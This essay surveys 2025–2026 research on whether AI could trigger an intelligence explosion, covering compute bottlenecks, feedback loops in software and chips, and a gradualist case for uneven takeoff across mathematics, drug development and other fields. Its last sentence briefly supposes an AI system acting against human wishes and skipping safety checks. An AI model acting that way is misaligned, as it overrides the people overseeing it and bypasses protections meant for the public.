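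The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies that OpenAI used nine times as much for research as for training in 2024, though the two sources may define research differently. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the elasticity if the true ratio was constant, but it could distort both results if the true ratio changed over the decade.

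The disagreement is largely about whether useful experiments must grow with the leading model. Eth and Davidson think small experiments can often replace large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate gives a one-time increase in the number of experiments but doesn't change whether an intelligence explosion occurs. For extrapolation to change that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at it as models grew.

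They might manage that. Eth and Davidson also suggest that AI could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop unpromising experiments early, and work on improvements that need little computing, such as better ways to prompt a model. They accept that relying on these workarounds could slow progress.

Cunningham and colleagues raise another difficulty, based on research by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that many past improvements to algorithms helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme case, a better algorithm would be useless until a company had enough chips to exploit it, so progress would stall if the supply of chips were fixed. But companies may have found such algorithms because they expected to keep buying chips. If they had expected a fixed supply, they would have had more reason to look for algorithms that suited it.

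### New estimates from 2026

Two papers from autumn 2026 estimate how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI must improve in two ways at once. It must take over research tasks quickly enough that the work left to people doesn't slow overall progress. It must also do more work with the same computing power, because otherwise a fixed set of chips will be spread over more and more tasks.

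Tadepalli finds that AI is probably taking over tasks fast enough, with a central estimate of 3.45 against a minimum of 1. For efficiency, he estimates that AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the number of researchers grew about 2.4-fold. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives returns of 1.07, much closer to the threshold, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

An intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though he warns that this figure is not a probability. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Tadepalli leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so his result doesn't settle the dispute that Whitfill and Wu examined. A severe shortage of computing power for either would make an explosion less likely than his simulations suggest.

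Cunningham and colleagues instead calculate how much each improvement in AI must speed up research. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

return to research × research gain per point × points gained from better software > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been growing roughly threefold a year. Each 2.7-fold improvement in software efficiency adds about 6.5 points. The research gain per point must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

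The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If all of that gain came from the 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make research about nine times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. But an average over 16 points can hide a rising trend, and they believe each point is becoming more valuable. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

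One paper therefore puts AI slightly above the threshold and the other puts it below, with errors large enough that either could be wrong. AI progress could still be fast below the threshold, because the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If research needs more chips to speed up, it is likely to get them.

### Three feedback loops

Improved software is only one way AI could help produce better AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, writing for the research organisation Forethought, describe three feedback loops. The table gives their estimates of the chance that each loop, on its own, could sustain accelerating progress, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war.

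| Loop | What AI improves | Time lag | Chance of accelerating | Possible gain in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and other software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10^13 times |
| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10^5 times on Earth |

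They expect AI to automate software research first and chip production last, because production needs capable robots throughout the supply chain. They put the chance of accelerating progress at 90% once all three loops are running. They think the slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because it depends least on new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, as long as raw materials don't run short.

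Davidson and colleagues call the chip technology loop virtual because they count only the cognitive work, but they note that experiments on hardware must take place in the physical world. Their time lag covers adapting factories and making chips, but not finding out whether a new material or process works, which can take much longer, as it did with copper wiring.

The historical evidence Davidson and colleagues use has a similar gap, because it doesn't separate thinking from experiments. Each time total spending on chip research doubled, computing power per dollar doubled about five times, but that spending paid for both. They expect that doubling the thinking alone would double computing power per dollar fewer times, though still more than once.

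*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, also expects chip manufacturing to dampen AI's self-improvement. It adds that even AI researchers working entirely in software would have to wait for the results of larger and larger experiments.

### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, extend the argument from AI to technology in general. They think AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years once its total research effort matches that of human researchers. Their model assumes that ideas get harder to find and that researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work, so research effort must grow 600-fold over a decade, nearly doubling every year, to produce a century of progress.

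In the paper's conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and software progress does not accelerate itself, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. The paper also gives this increase as ten-billion-fold, but fivefold growth for ten years produces the lower figure.

So far the calculation treats research as pure thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments, physical labour and equipment will slow research down, so they raise the required growth in research effort. They round 600 up to about 1,000 and multiply by ten, which gives 10,000-fold growth. Growth in their conservative scenario still exceeds this by a factor of about 1,000.

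Whether this allowance is enough depends on how thinking and experiments combine. Multiplying by ten makes sense if extra thinking can always replace missing experiments, though less efficiently. If the number and length of experiments stay fixed, Amdahl's law applies and no amount of thinking is enough. Thinking took 51% of the time in the eight biomedical projects. Making it 1,000 times faster would have made the projects 2.022 times as fast, and making it 10,000 times faster would have made them only 2.024 times as fast.

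MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to expect a century of progress in a decade anyway. Overall progress is an average, so fast fields can make up for slow ones. If a third of progress came from fields that sped up 28-fold and the rest didn't speed up at all, the average speedup would be tenfold. But progress in such a decade would be spread across fields very differently than in a past century. Their list of the last century's developments includes penicillin, jet aircraft and high-yield crops, all of which needed extensive physical tests.

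They also expect AI to make much better use of experiments, by spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing them and analysing the results. AI could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. This reply is stronger because it challenges the assumption that the number of experiments stays fixed. The eight projects would have gone 3.6 times as fast if thinking had been instant and the experiments had taken a fifth as long, and 18 times as fast if ethics approval and publication had been instant too. For this kind of research, a century of progress in a decade would require changes in institutions as well as in laboratories.

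MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI researchers could be experts in many fields at once and study one problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes. But these advantages would mostly add more thinking, which is already plentiful in their scenario. A single allowance for all of technology also hides how much fields differ. Mathematics hardly needs an allowance, while drug development would need shorter or fewer trials to speed up, however much thinking AI supplied.

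### The gradualist case

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the speed of an AI takeoff will depend largely on what happens after invention. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the products people build with them, and from organisations' slower adoption of those products. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around them. Where mistakes are dangerous, as with self-driving cars, developers also have to gather experience gradually in the real world. AI could therefore matter as much as electricity and still take decades to transform the economy.

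Histories of technology support the claim that adoption adds a long delay. For the energy technologies that Gross and colleagues studied, much of the time they took to reach wide use came after the first sale, and faster invention would have done little to shorten that period.

Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan developed the position further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They regard AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this would produce superintelligence. They still expect how soon AI's effects arrive to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's abilities.

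Recent evidence on adoption partly supports them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

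The gradualist argument is weakest for AI companies. They build the tools and employ the people who use them, and they seldom need anyone's permission to change how they do research. At OpenAI, the share of computing used for AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. A software intelligence explosion could begin while hospitals and factories are still deciding how to use older models.

It might still depend on outsiders for chips and electricity. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

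### Mathematics and medicine in 2026

By late 2026 AI had settled famous problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, but no AI-discovered drug had won approval. Genewein and colleagues list several of the mathematical results, including a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in a finite time. Another is a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. The AI-discovered drug rentosertib had only just entered phase 3 trials.

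| Field | What a decisive test requires | Typical time for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | A proof checker or an expert reader | No physical wait |
| AI research | Chips for a training run | Up to about 3 months |
| Enzyme engineering | Cells or cell extract, and someone or something to handle them | Hours to 6 weeks per round |
| Drug development | Patients, clinics and regulators | 28.5 months on average for a phase 3 trial, then review |

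The breakdown of research time predicts this pattern, since mathematics is almost all thinking and drug development is mostly trials and waiting. But the ease of verifying proofs could also explain much of it. A proof checker can easily and reliably check whether a formal proof is correct. Developers can train models on huge numbers of these results, and a model can discard its failed attempts before anyone reads them. AI may therefore be ahead in mathematics partly because it has become better at mathematics than at biology.

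Failures also matter less when results are quick and cheap to check. OpenAI's October release contained roughly one family of results for every eleven problems posed, and drugs that enter trials succeed at a similar rate. But a failed proof wastes some computing time, while a failed drug can waste several years and tens of millions of dollars.

A field such as philosophy, which has neither experiments nor an easy way to check answers, would be a better test of how much waiting matters. If waiting were the only obstacle, AI should be transforming philosophy as quickly as mathematics. Kapoor and his co-authors instead see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Cunningham and colleagues similarly expect rapid gains first in "narrow" abilities such as mathematics and software, and possibly in broader ones later.

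A drug project takes 13.5 years in the Eli Lilly model, so one that began in late 2019 would win approval in 2033. The lack of an approved AI-discovered drug in 2026 is therefore very weak evidence about how good AI is at finding drugs, though it shows how long the rest of the process takes.

### An uneven takeoff

On this evidence, AI will most likely take off unevenly, transforming some fields years before others. Mathematics and software are already changing quickly, and AI research could accelerate further if computing power doesn't hold it back. Fields with short experimental rounds, such as enzyme engineering, would probably come next. Most new drugs, structural materials and aircraft would take longer. For some years, AI might reason far better than any person while doctors still prescribed mostly medicines that people had discovered. Genewein and colleagues also think a series of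 transformations may be more likely than a single step.

Fields could progress at more similar rates if the fast ones slowed down. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will slow or level off by 2030, for example because of shortages of data or energy. They also find it plausible that it will accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

Rapid automation of physical work could instead help the slow fields catch up. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an "industrial explosion" in which robots build factories, power plants and more robots. Laboratories could then multiply without waiting for skilled staff. At first this would mainly increase the number of experiments, since an alloy that must withstand a year of stress would still need a year of testing. Better predictions based on data from those experiments might later make some long tests unnecessary.

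It is unclear how soon this could happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate how manufactured goods get cheaper with solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while total capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. That took nearly 50 years, but robots that could build more robots might spread much faster.

The takeoff could also be faster if people accepted less evidence before using a new technology. Trials and review took up most of the time before Moderna's vaccine was authorised. Regulators allowed HIV drugs onto the market with less evidence than usual, and they could do the same for other treatments if AI's predictions proved reliable. Others might skip safety checks altogether, such as a government at war or an AI system acting against human wishes.
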